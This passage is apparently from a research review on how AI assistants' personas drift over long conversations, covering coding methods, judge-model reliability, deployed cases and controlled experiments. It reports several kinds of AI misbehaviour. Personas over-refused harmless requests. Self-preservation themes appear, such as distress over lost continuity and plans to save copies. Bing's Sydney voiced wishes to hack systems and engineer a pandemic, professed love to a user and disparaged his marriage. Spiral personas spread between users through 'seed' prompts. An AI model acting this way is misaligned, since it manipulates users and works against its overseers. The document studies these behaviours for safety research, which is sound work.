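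Word patterns are easier to interpret. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used software to find groups of words that distinguish a model's text in a persona from its text without one. For Gaston, the boastful hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, one group was "Gaston" and "fights", while a group typical of text without a persona was "As", "an" and "AI". As conversations went on, the persona groups became rarer and the no-persona groups became more common, which fits a return to the model's default behavior.

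However, the software can only find differences between the two groups of text it compares. If Gaston gradually turned into HAL, the count would show the Gaston patterns disappearing but no HAL patterns replacing them. "As an AI" might even become more common, which would make the change look like a return to the default Assistant. Adding text from models playing HAL and similar characters would let researchers tell these outcomes apart.

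### How a question can shape the result

Sometimes the researcher's question produces the text being coded. In an informal experiment from February 2026, a researcher gave DeepSeek V3 the 1,000 longest conversations in a public dataset and, at the end of each one, asked the model to feel deeply into whichever part of it was most alive. The researcher converted the answers into embeddings, compressed them and looked for clusters. Several methods found five clusters, which the researcher tentatively interpreted as states the model tends to settle into.

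The methods all used the same compressed data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A bigger problem is the request's premise that the model has parts and that one of them feels alive. A model that follows prompts well will describe such a part whether or not the conversation has changed the model.

The clusters also considerably reflected the content of the conversations being answered. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one of the five clusters consisted of sensual answers. The researcher trained a simple statistical model on half of the conversations to predict the answer's cluster from the conversation alone. On the other half, its average Cohen's kappa was 0.505, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

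A commenter proposed repeating the experiment with a very different question, such as asking the model to describe its current processing state or to name a word or image without explaining it. If the five clusters disappeared, that would mean they had depended on the request about feelings as well as on the conversations. If they remained, that would be better evidence of stable states, although the conversation topics could still explain them.

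The same problem would affect a study of the running example. "Are you afraid of what happens when we finish?" introduces fear, so a fearful answer wouldn't count as new. A more neutral question would be "What should happen after this conversation?" *SPASM*'s motivation question refers to "this stage of your life", which makes sense for a model playing a human client but could prompt an AI assistant to invent a life. Researchers should use several questions with different assumptions and check whether the same content appears in the conversation unprompted.

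### Measuring agreement between coders

Coders can agree often without having a useful code. If a feature is rare, two people who almost never mark it will agree on nearly every transcript. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing their actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders check 100 transcripts for hidden goals. They both mark the same 10 and leave the same 80 unmarked. Each coder also marks five that the other doesn't, so they disagree on the remaining 10. Their observed agreement is 90 out of 100, or 0.90.

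Each coder has marked 15 transcripts, or 15%. If they had marked that many at random, both would mark a given transcript with probability 0.15² and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.85². The chance agreement is

0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745,

and so

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

Now suppose that both coders mark the same single transcript, both leave 89 unmarked, and they again split evenly on the other 10. They still agree on 90 out of 100, but chance agreement rises to about 0.887 and kappa falls to about 0.11. They have agreed on one hidden goal and disagreed on 10 possible ones. A study should therefore report kappa separately for each code, because "90% agreement" alone would hide this disagreement, as would an average over many codes if the others were easier.

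Kappa also depends on how researchers choose the sample. Moore and colleagues checked their codes on 560 messages, half chosen at random and half from messages that the judge model had marked. Three people coded each message, and the study measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders. They were unanimous on 88% of the random half (kappa 0.555) and 60% of the marked half (kappa 0.444). Kappa for the whole sample was 0.613, higher than for either half.

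This is possible because the random half contained mostly clear negatives, while the marked half contained many positives. In the combined figure, the coders get credit for the easy differences between the two halves. The random half is the better guide to how well a code works in ordinary conversations.

Coders can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, on a code that measures the wrong thing. For example, two fans of *2001* might both label every polite refusal as HAL-like, even though most are not.

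### Blind coding and judge models

Coders who know that a message comes from turn 20 of a conversation about shutdown may expect to find self-preservation in it. Researchers should therefore hide the turn and experimental condition from coders. They can do this by removing turn numbers and system prompts, then mixing early and late messages from all conditions. They can also ask coders to guess each message's turn and condition. If the guesses are much better than chance, the text still reveals this information.

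Coders who see only isolated messages can't apply the novelty rule, which requires the earlier conversation. Splitting the work between two groups would solve this. The first group would label isolated messages for hidden goals, confinement and the other codes. The second would read the full conversation and judge only whether the user or the prompt had introduced each labeled idea. These coders would know which turn each message came from, but they wouldn't decide whether it contained a hidden goal.

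Human coders also should not see a judge model's labels, or they may just agree with them. *SPASM*'s annotation software hid these labels from two people who looked for echoing. They agreed on 92% of 200 conversations, with a kappa of 0.72.

Large studies can hardly avoid using judge models, since few research teams could read 391,562 messages. Moore and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash score how well each message fitted a code from 0 to 10, and for most codes they counted a score of 7 or more as a match. Its agreement with the majority of the human coders had a kappa of 0.566, not far below the agreement among the humans. But of the 280 messages it marked as matches, a majority of the human coders agreed on only 166 (59%). For the code on users' violent thoughts, two researchers checked all 133 messages the model had marked and confirmed 82.

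A judge model that performs well in one condition can also fail in another. In *SPASM*'s ordinary transcripts, where echoing was common, human coders confirmed 97% of the echoing the judge model reported. They found no echoing in the relabelled transcripts, but the judge model still reported it in 3 to 24% of conversations, depending on which models were talking. Anyone relying on the judge model alone would have concluded that relabelling reduced echoing but didn't eliminate it.

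False alarms can greatly weaken the evidence for an archetype. In the previous section's invented example, a plan to save copies appeared in 20% of conversations under the archetype explanation and 2% under mirroring, a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose a judge model detects 90% of real plans and also reports a plan in 5% of conversations without one. It would then report plans in 22% of conversations under the archetype explanation and 6.7% under mirroring, so the likelihood ratio for a reported plan is only about 3.3.

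Researchers can estimate these error rates by having people code a random sample from each condition, including messages that the judge model didn't mark. More than one person should code the sample. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared their judge model with 250 ratings by one of the researchers and found substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.65), but ratings from one person can't show how much two people would have differed.

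A judge model has probably been trained on the same stories about HAL as the model it is judging, so it may find an AI archetype in a transcript that doesn't contain one. For example, if an assistant writes "I'd prefer that you didn't end this session" only because a calculation is unfinished, the judge might report self-preservation. Using judge models from several companies may not help, because they could all have been trained on the same stories. Their agreement would then partly reflect how machines behave in fiction.

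The judge model's instructions can make this worse. Lu and colleagues told their judge which role the tested model had been assigned, because the judge had to decide whether the model was playing that role. In a test for HAL, naming the role would give away what the judge is meant to find. It would be safer to leave out the character's name and ask about specific features, such as whether the speaker tries to prevent its own shutdown.

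Researchers can test whether the speaker's identity biases a judge model's coding. They could take a message such as "I'd prefer that you didn't end this session", attribute it to an AI in one copy and to a human therapist in another, and leave everything else the same. If the judge model reports self-preservation more often for the AI, the speaker's identity is affecting its coding. Human coders should take the same test, since films about AI may have biased them too.

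## Transcripts from deployed assistants

The best-known examples of drift come from people's conversations with ordinary chatbots. Nobody designed these conversations to test one explanation against another, so their value as evidence depends on how much of the context survives and why someone chose to publish them.

### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked with it for two hours, and the newspaper published the transcript two days later. According to Fox News, the chatbot's stated desires included being human, hacking computers, stealing nuclear codes and engineering a deadly pandemic. Fortune (2023) reported that it also kept declaring its love for Roose and told him that his spouse didn't love him.

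Roose himself had raised several of the themes that make this sound like a machine from a film. He told The Ringer (2023) that he began by asking about the chatbot's capabilities and which ones it lacked but wished it had, which led to a discussion of its limitations. He then explained Carl Jung's idea of the shadow self, a dark part of a person that holds secret, repressed desires, and asked about the chatbot's own.

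The chatbot's first answer was close to a denial. Pirate Wires quotes it as saying that it didn't know if it had a shadow self, didn't think it had anything to hide and was "just a chat mode". It also described what a shadow self would feel if it had one. Fox News reported that, in this hypothetical, it was tired of being confined to chat mode. Under the previous section's coding rules, the hidden self counts as Roose's idea. The confinement counts as partly new, because he had asked about limitations but, by his account, not about the chatbot being held against its will. The answer also counts as compliance, because Roose requested something of this kind by asking about a shadow self.

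The destructive wishes are harder to code. Roose's explanation of Jung mentioned no weapons, computers or diseases, so the chatbot seems to have supplied at least some of the specifics, much as Claude supplied the paperclips. Still, almost any writer asked for a computer's darkest desires would think of hacking, so the wishes are only weak evidence that the chatbot was drawing on an archetype rather than following the prompt.

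The declarations of love are the best candidate for new content, since questions about capabilities or a shadow self don't require them, let alone a remark about the user's marriage. But the declarations don't fit HAL 9000, and they fit a jealous human lover at least as well as they fit Samantha from *Her*.

The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, which Fortune reports was the developers' code name for the project. The name therefore probably came from Microsoft's instructions or training, so it isn't evidence of a hidden self either.

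Microsoft published its own explanation on the Wednesday night, hours before Roose's column appeared, GeekWire reported. In *The new Bing & Edge*, the company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the designers hadn't intended. It suggested that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering (a form of degradation) and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions (mirroring). Both causes are plausible, but neither explains why a chatbot would comment on Roose's marriage. Microsoft also didn't say how many long sessions went wrong.

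An opinion piece in Pirate Wires argues that the chatbot was searching the web for what Sydney doesn't like and for the shadow self, then summarising the results. If so, some content that looks new came from web pages in the model's context and would count as introduced by the prompt. Settling this would require a log that includes the search results.

Roose wasn't the only person to report on Sydney. The *'Bing Sydney AI' directory* lists a 2022 complaint, from before the public launch, titled "This AI Chatbot 'Sidney' Is Misbehaving". It also lists 2023 articles about the chatbot claiming feelings and naming its enemies. These reports make it less likely that Roose's questions alone caused the behavior. But they all concern one product, so a character created by post-training would explain any resemblance between them as well as an archetype would.

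### Spiral personas

Reports from many users give a better chance of testing convergence. In 2025, people began posting on Reddit that they had "awakened" an AI. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts and found that the characters had a lot in common. Lopez named them spiral personas because they wrote constantly about spirals and recursion. The personas called their self-awareness "the Flame" and decorated their messages with alchemical symbols, especially triangles. Many described an "ache", which Lopez interprets as distress at having no continuity after a chat ends. Such distress would come close to the code for self-preservation.

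If unconnected users received the same rare symbols, the symbols must have come from something they shared, most likely the model. Lopez found some evidence that users were unconnected. Some were upset to discover that other people had posted insights they thought were their own, and assumed that someone had copied them.

However, many users were connected to each other. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a "seed", a short prompt from the internet that was supposed to awaken an AI. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a similar persona. Users also saved "spores", files describing a persona so they could restore it later or move it to another company's model. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, treats seeds and spores as ways for the personas to spread between users and models. Gizmodo also reported on people who gathered on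 Discord and Reddit around these experiences, and on a community that shared the symbols.

When a user pastes in a seed about spirals and the model replies about spirals, the model is following the prompt. A user who has only read posts about spirals may still use their vocabulary, and the model can then mirror it. Lopez also found a few personas that opposed the spiral ideology, and he thought they were mirroring their users' views.

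Searching for spirals can also turn up many examples that arose by chance. Lopez roughly estimates that people started 15.8 billion conversations with GPT-4o, the model behind most of the cases, between April 1 and August 7, 2025. If one conversation in 10 million turned to spirals purely by chance, there would still be 1,580 of them, enough to fill a long report. But the spirals often came with flames and alchemical triangles, which copying explains more easily than chance and selection do.

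Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, although OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024. Cases then increased suddenly at the start of April. Lopez mainly suspects a March 27 update to the model. ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats on April 10, too late to explain the start of the increase unless OpenAI had already been testing the feature. If the update caused the increase, that would make it more likely that post-training created the character, because an archetype from the original pretraining text should have been available in 2024. But a popular seed could also have caused a sudden increase.

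Lopez also tested whether the symbols meant the same thing to different models. He gave several models a message made of emojis and symbols and told them only that it was intended for an AI. ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 produced loosely similar interpretations about connection and freedom from restrictions. Kimi K2 read it as advice on protecting human imagination, and Claude Sonnet 4 denied seeing any meaning. Lopez points out that most of the emojis had their usual meanings, so the partial agreement shows that several models can read such messages, but not whether they would invent them without being asked.

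Moore and colleagues studied chat logs rather than relying on what users chose to post. However, they studied only people who reported harm, and they excluded logs that showed no delusions. In 18 of the 19 remaining logs, the chatbot claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient, but because the logs were selected this way, that figure can't be used to estimate how often chatbots do this in general.

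The logs preserve the order of the messages. Moore and colleagues found that after a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely as usual to claim sentience within the next three messages. Mirroring would produce this pattern, but so would an hour-long discussion of sentience in which both kinds of message were already common. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a fictional character. A log of only the last day would not have included the original request for a story.

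### An agent that lost its persona

Sometimes the cause of a change doesn't appear in the visible conversation. In February 2026, the user of Paul, a personal AI agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5, greeted it on Discord. The agent answered as if Paul were someone else and denied that it could send messages on Discord. The user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent seemed to become Paul again.

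In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated the incident. Before the greeting, the agent had answered a series of "heartbeats", automatic messages that told it to check whether anything needed doing. The failure never occurred in 46 tests that kept the persona in the system prompt throughout, including an exact replay of the incident. This counted against Fraile Navarro's initial suspicion that the repetitive heartbeat exchanges had gradually displaced the persona.

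The cause was a fault in the software that ran the agent. The software added Paul's persona to the system prompt when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. In a check of two consecutive turns, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478. The earlier conversation, with Paul's messages in it, was still there.

Fraile Navarro then varied whether the persona stayed in the system prompt and what happened before a person greeted the agent. The table shows how often the agent failed to speak as Paul in its reply to the greeting.

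| Persona in the system prompt | Exchanges before the greeting | Agent treated Paul as someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions |
| First turn only | 1 heartbeat | 8 of 10 |
| First turn only | 3 heartbeats | 7 of 10 |
| First turn only | 7 heartbeats | 6 of 10 |
| First turn only | 15 heartbeats | 10 of 10 |
| First turn only | A conversation with a person, rich in details of the persona | 0 of 20 |

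One heartbeat was enough to cause the failure in most sessions, and more heartbeats didn't reliably make it more common. A gradual loss of the persona would have produced a steadier rise. The last row shows that the conversation can sometimes sustain a persona after its instructions disappear. But this conversation had a human speaker and also contained more about Paul than the heartbeats did, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. When Fraile Navarro put the persona back into the system prompt for the greeting, the agent answered as Paul in all 10 sessions.

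The user's correction was much less effective than it had seemed in February, restoring normal conversation in only 13 of 37 affected sessions. In one failed attempt, the agent thought the correction was part of a conversation between the user and Paul, and concluded that it was "not for me".

Most agents that resumed a normal conversation did not become Paul again. When Fraile Navarro asked, "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 recovered agents answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose system prompt had always contained the persona. These figures depend on a coding scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both Paul and the underlying model. The revised scheme classifies answers by which of the two the agent claims to be and which it describes as a label or a component. The result was similar under the original scheme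 and judge (0 of 18 compared with 15 of 17).

Nothing in these answers points to an AI archetype, though an agent that speaks of itself as another person may seem uncanny. The assistant typically answered "I'm Claude", as we would expect if it had returned to its default. The answers were also coherent, since an assistant that can read Paul's messages but no longer has instructions to be Paul might reasonably conclude that Paul is somebody else.

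Prompt following could also explain the apparent return to default. The 27,478 characters left in the system prompt came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the agent may have adopted the identity in those instructions. A useful control would remove them too, or replace them with instructions for an assistant with a different name. The study also covers only one model, and its scoring measured loss of identity, not hidden goals or fear of shutdown.

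### What better logs would contain

Paul's case shows why a log needs the full context sent to the model at every turn, including the system prompt, search results, uploaded files and any memories from earlier chats. It also needs the model's original output. Fraile Navarro calculated that the software would have discarded 9 of the 37 failed replies before the user saw them and removed a telltale acknowledgement of the heartbeat from another 19.

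The log should record the exact model version and the product through which the user reached it. Moore and colleagues attributed 81% of the chats they studied to GPT-4o but couldn't identify the model for nine of their participants. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of 56 conversations of 20 turns each, found that ChatGPT's chat interface behaved very differently from the programming interface that researchers normally use. A model's name alone therefore doesn't identify the system a user was talking to.

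Researchers also need conversations from all users, or a random sample of them, because a test of drift has to include conversations in which nothing strange happened. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. These records would help researchers study harm, but they would leave out the ordinary conversations.

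With such logs, researchers could test the competing accounts of the spiral personas. They could exclude every conversation in which the user or a stored memory had introduced spirals, then compare the rest before and after the March 27 update. Suppose spirals appeared in 40 of every 10 million remaining conversations before the update and 4,000 of every 10 million afterwards. That would be good evidence that the update mattered, especially if people still using the old version on the same days saw no increase.

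Even with complete logs, comparing early turns with late ones could mislead a researcher, because users decide when to stop. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations are romantic from the start. By turn 50, 9 of those 10 are still going, but only 9 of the other 90. The share of romantic conversations has risen from 10% to 50%, although no assistant has changed. Following each conversation from its first turn removes this error, but removing the user's influence on what the assistant writes requires experiments that replay the same user messages under controlled conditions.

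## Long-conversation experiments: decline, return to default, or a new character

In controlled experiments, several groups have found that an assistant's character often changes as a conversation gets longer. The direction of the change depends partly on whether the assistant started with an assigned persona or as the default Assistant.

### How length can change behaviour

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, components called attention heads draw information from the tokens already in the context. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share of the attention is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

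π(t) = α(t, 1) + α(t, 2) + … + α(t, s),

where s is the number of tokens in the system prompt and α(t, i) is the weight on token i when the context is t tokens long. If all the weights were equal, the share would be s/t. A system prompt of 200 tokens would get 20% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, but only 2% in a context of 10,000.

In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot their own system prompts, such as "Always reply in French," and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. They then went back to each round, replaced the message to one copy with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, for example one that estimates how likely a text is to be French. On average over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own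 prompt less and less. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, although it had seen only the partner's messages. Following the partner's prompt is a form of mirroring, so even this simple set-up mixed two of the rival explanations.

Li and colleagues measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. In the attention head they plotted, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply by its next turn. If the model attended equally to every token, the share would decline smoothly as the conversation grew, whoever was writing. The partner's text therefore seems to matter more than length alone. They suggest that a model's own writing stays close to what is already in the context, while another speaker can introduce something quite different.

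They also acknowledge that falling attention and drift were only correlated. They tested a method that gives the system prompt extra attention as the model writes, and it offered a better trade-off between following the prompt and general performance than two alternatives. This is some evidence that attention affects drift, though extra attention to an instruction might help a model follow it whatever caused the drift.

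Later work has mostly confirmed the decline. According to the review in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Robinette and colleagues found it in several model architectures, and Yan and colleagues found that models gradually forgot users' instructions and went back to their default responses. Dongre and colleagues found that the divergence eventually levelled off, so an assistant doesn't necessarily keep drifting throughout a conversation.

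Even if the system prompt does lose influence, this doesn't determine what replaces the specified persona.

### Measuring degradation

The easiest sign of degradation to count is verbatim repetition. A program can list every sequence of five words in the assistant's messages and calculate

repetition = 1 − (number of different sequences) / (total number of sequences).

The result is 0 if every sequence is new. It approaches 1 if the assistant keeps repeating one sentence, as can happen when two models are left talking to each other.

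The compression ratio is the size of a text file divided by its compressed size. Ordinary compression programs save space by storing repeated passages only once, so repetitive text has a higher ratio. For example, 10,000 characters of normal prose might shrink to 4,000, a ratio of 2.5, while the same few sentences repeated for 10,000 characters might shrink to 500, a ratio of 20. Longer texts tend to compress better, so researchers should compare passages of equal length.

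A coder or a judge model has to identify contradictions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a judge model rate from 1 to 5 how well each message agreed with the assigned character's background. If an assistant playing Gaston says it is a language model, the rating falls, but the default Assistant would say the same thing, so the lower rating may reflect a return to default rather than degradation. Only contradictions between the assistant's own recent statements are a good sign of degradation.

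Researchers can also insert the same tasks at different points in separate copies of the conversation and measure accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one set of tasks with rules that a program can check, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions in a reply.

To find out whether length caused a decline, researchers need a neutral conversation of the same length. For the running example, this could be 20 turns about growing tomatoes, with the same system prompt and about the same number of tokens. If the assistant expresses a wish for its successors' survival as often after this conversation as after the one about shutdown, the shutdown discussion wasn't needed to produce the wish. Meaningless filler is a weaker control, because it matches the length but gives the model no conversation to take part in.

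A model can degrade partially and still write fluent text. *ContextEcho* asked models for a single computer command with no introduction or formatting. Four Claude models followed this instruction 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points less often after real working sessions than after filler. Many of the failures were readable replies in the wrong format, which a search for broken sentences would miss. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still followed instructions that specified the exact output, such as a one-word answer.

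Researchers could also mistake a performance for decline, because some AI characters speak in fragments. As an astronaut disconnects HAL 9000 in *2001*, the computer repeats himself, loses his train of thought and slowly sings a song. A model that played this scene well would get a high repetition score. Researchers could make a separate copy of the conversation and ask the model there to summarise a paragraph. If it does this as well as it did at the start, the fragments are more likely to be a performance. A poor summary wouldn't prove decline, because the model could be acting out that failure too.

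### Return to the default

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the best test so far of what a model moves toward as its persona fades. They gave models eight fictional characters to play and created two kinds of conversation for each. In one, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the other, the user asked questions taken from real chatbot conversations, such as how to make shortbread. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the same test questions after each cut. They did the same with models that had no persona, so any general effect of conversation length should appear in both groups.

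The characters' style, knowledge and consistency all declined, and did so faster when the user asked for practical help. After a full conversation, the software that searches for distinctive word patterns found 41% fewer differences between models with and without a persona (95% confidence interval 36.5 to 45.7%). Models with a persona initially answered more harmful requests than models without one, but this difference shrank as the conversations went on. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first gave an in-character answer to a question about how to hurt someone, but refused the same question after 102 rounds.

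None of the conversations filled the model's context window. The longest had about 110,000 tokens, in a model that can handle 262,000. Larger models lost less of their personas, but even the largest ones lost some.

One result doesn't fit a simple return to default. Models with a persona refused more harmless requests than the default at the start, and they refused even more during the interviews. This moved them further from the default, unless the models without a persona changed in the same way.

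The evidence of degradation in this experiment is also weaker than it first appears. The decline in answers to general instructions was on the measure where the judge model agreed least with a human rater (a kappa of 0.12). Agreement was low partly because the two answers being compared were sometimes equally good. Accuracy on the tasks that a program could check also declined in the practical conversations, but most of the changes were not statistically significant.

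The main limitation for the archetype claim is that the researchers measured how close the models were to the assigned character and to the default, but not to any third character. HAL was one of the eight starting personas, but his results would be hard to interpret even on their own, because his description called him an advanced artificial intelligence while the instructions for every character said not to reveal being an AI. The judge model also lowered a character's consistency rating for mentioning that it was a language model.

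The user messages came from a fixed list and never responded to what the model had just written. This makes the models easier to compare, but it prevents escalation where a user encourages a strange remark and the model then makes a stranger one.

### Movement away from the default

*ContextEcho* tested models that had no assigned persona. The researchers collected 57 long working sessions, mostly programming, from 29 people who had used AI coding tools. In the main comparison, they gave one of these sessions to 23 models from 10 organisations. The session had 9,643 agent steps (individual actions such as writing a message or running a command). They asked the test questions at 12 points, each time in a separate copy of the context.

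The main results come from five questions about programming and the model itself, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant fully like the default Assistant. After filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically said it had no personal preferences. After part of the real session, it chose Python and praised the instant feedback.

For 17 of the 23 models, the average score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0.83 points. Llama 3.3 70B seemed stable, scoring about 2.6 in both conditions, so it kept the default manner. Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed stable, but it scored only about 0.9 in both, so it was already expressing preferences after filler and had little room to fall further. In September 2026, the researchers added newer models and again found large differences.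 Claude Opus 5 fell by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 fell by almost nothing.

Much of this change began too early for conversation length to explain it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 points after the first agent step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 but reached 0.68 by step 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and then shrank slightly. This early gap, which didn't grow, suggests that the models were responding to the kind of text they were given, as the prompt-following explanation predicts.

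Shortening the context didn't reliably reverse the change either. When a coding session gets too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.019), within the range of ±0.08 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. This counts against the idea that length alone maintains the change. But a summary keeps much of a session's content, so we can't tell from this result what would happen if the content were removed too.

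Length may still have had some effect. In one comparison, the score was 0.200 points lower than with filler and 0.684 points lower than in a fresh conversation. If both figures cover the same sessions, filler alone accounted for about 70% of the fall from a fresh conversation. A researcher who compared turn 20 only with turn 1 would have attributed the whole fall to the conversation's content.

Some models may also have been copying Claude, which had written the assistant's side of the session that all 23 models read. For most of them, the "earlier replies" therefore came from another company's model. In the larger collection, sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code produced about twice as much drift as sessions from OpenAI's Codex. The two groups of sessions differed in other ways too, so Claude's style may not explain the gap.

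The average gap across all sessions was 0.165 points according to the main judge model, but only 0.037 when the researchers combined five judges. However, they found a similar shift in the main session without a judge, by counting features such as hedging phrases and statements of preference.

A favourite programming language is poor evidence of an AI archetype, because a human programmer would have one too. The models also kept answering questions about who they were much as the default Assistant would. The scoring scale couldn't have identified an archetype anyway, because a cheerful colleague who loves Python and a machine that dreads disconnection could both score 0.

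### What reminders can show

If an assistant drifts because its system prompt has lost influence, repeating the prompt should help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested this in 1,200 conversations with four models. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day, and another model played the friend. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

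The researchers compared three kinds of reminder. One repeated the whole persona description, and another briefly told the model to remember its persona. For the third, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote tailored advice. The first two came either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved by more than about 4.3 points, while the tailored advice came only when the score had moved that far. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply.

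| Reminder | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in the rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Brief reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Brief reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored advice, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

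All the reminders slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Waiting for drift before sending a reminder was no better overall than following a schedule.

The 87% figure overstates how well the tailored advice worked over the whole conversation, because it leaves out the steep fall between turns 4 and 8, before any reminder could have an effect. From turn 4 to turn 28, students with tailored advice lost 7.7 points, about 61% less than the 19.9 points lost by students without reminders. The advice also drew on the same 18 symptoms that the judges later scored. If it told a student to seem more restless, the judges then scored restlessness, so a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean the student was playing the whole character better.

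The experiment supports the idea that a persona has more influence when its description is close to the latest message. When the full persona was repeated on a fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.82 points over intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.19 over those without one, though the latter include the steep early fall. Forgetting may not fully explain the decline, because some of the same researchers had earlier found that models could still describe their personas consistently when asked, even as their behaviour in open conversation drifted.

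The study had no condition without a persona, so it can't show whether the student became more like the default Assistant as the persona faded. No human checked the ratings. The students may also have shown fewer symptoms later because they had already described the lost homework and missed deadlines and had less left to report.

A reminder can also help for reasons unrelated to the lost persona. In *ContextEcho*, a short exchange raised the average score in a group of 10 sessions from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. But the exchange told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which nearly gave away the answer to a question about the most beautiful kind of code. Exchanges of the same form on irrelevant topics, such as converting kilometres to metres, also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16. A study that repeats the system prompt at turn 19 should therefore also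 test an irrelevant message of the same length and form.

Even with that control, a successful reminder wouldn't reveal where the assistant had been heading.

### Measuring the distance to both

None of these three experiments measured whether a model moved closer to HAL or any other AI archetype. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did find movement toward the model's default. A fall in persona fidelity therefore fits a return to default at least as well as it fits a move toward an archetype. To tell the two apart, researchers need to measure the model's distance to both.

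The table shows two invented conversations. Both assistants start with the same specified persona, and a smaller distance means a more similar character.

| Conversation and turn | Distance from the start | Distance to the default | Distance to the archetype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, turn 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| A, turn 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| A, turn 20 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| B, turn 10 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
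| B, turn 20 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

The two conversations are identical if we measure only the distance from the start. Measuring only the distance to the archetype would also be misleading, because it falls in both. Assistant A is returning to its default, but this also brings it closer to the archetype because both are AI characters. Only B ends nearer to the archetype than to the default. An assistant that was breaking down might also be 5.0 from its starting point, but it wouldn't move steadily toward either character.

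As a reference point for the default, researchers can send the same user messages to the same model without a system prompt and measure it at the same turn, since the default may also change in a long conversation. For the archetype, they can tell the model to play HAL, but they should measure it in the first few turns. By turn 20, the model playing HAL might also be returning to its default, and an assistant that was only returning to its default would then seem to be approaching HAL.

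## Experiments that vary what the user says

An assistant's character may depend on its user's topic and attitude. To study the effect of topic, Lu and colleagues had language models play users who wanted help with code, help with writing, emotional support or a discussion about AI.

### Four kinds of conversation

The assistants were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had no system prompt, so each began as its default Assistant. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users. The researchers wrote five user characters for each kind of conversation, and Kimi K2 generated 20 topics for each character. Each pairing of an assistant with a user model therefore produced 100 conversations of each kind, or 3,600 in total, with up to 15 turns per conversation.

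One user was a student who wanted help with physics and computer science problem sets. Another was a graduate student who wrote late at night about perfectionism. A third was a media artist who treated conversations with AI as collaborative world-building.

At each turn, the researchers measured how closely the assistant's internal activity resembled its default Assistant character. In coding and writing conversations, the average stayed within the Assistant's normal range, although Gemma moved somewhat when users asked for particular creative voices. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI, all three models moved further from the Assistant, whichever model played the user.

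The models started at their default, so this movement can't be a return to it. These averages also don't identify a new character, so they can't establish the claim in Anthropic's summary for general readers that the models began to play other characters.

In the base models, the Assistant end of the scale was associated with therapists, consultants and coaches, so a model that was only acting as a therapist would probably have stayed near the default. In one case study, Qwen instead told an isolated user, "I will be with you forever." That sounds more like a devoted companion, though the companion could as easily be human as a machine.

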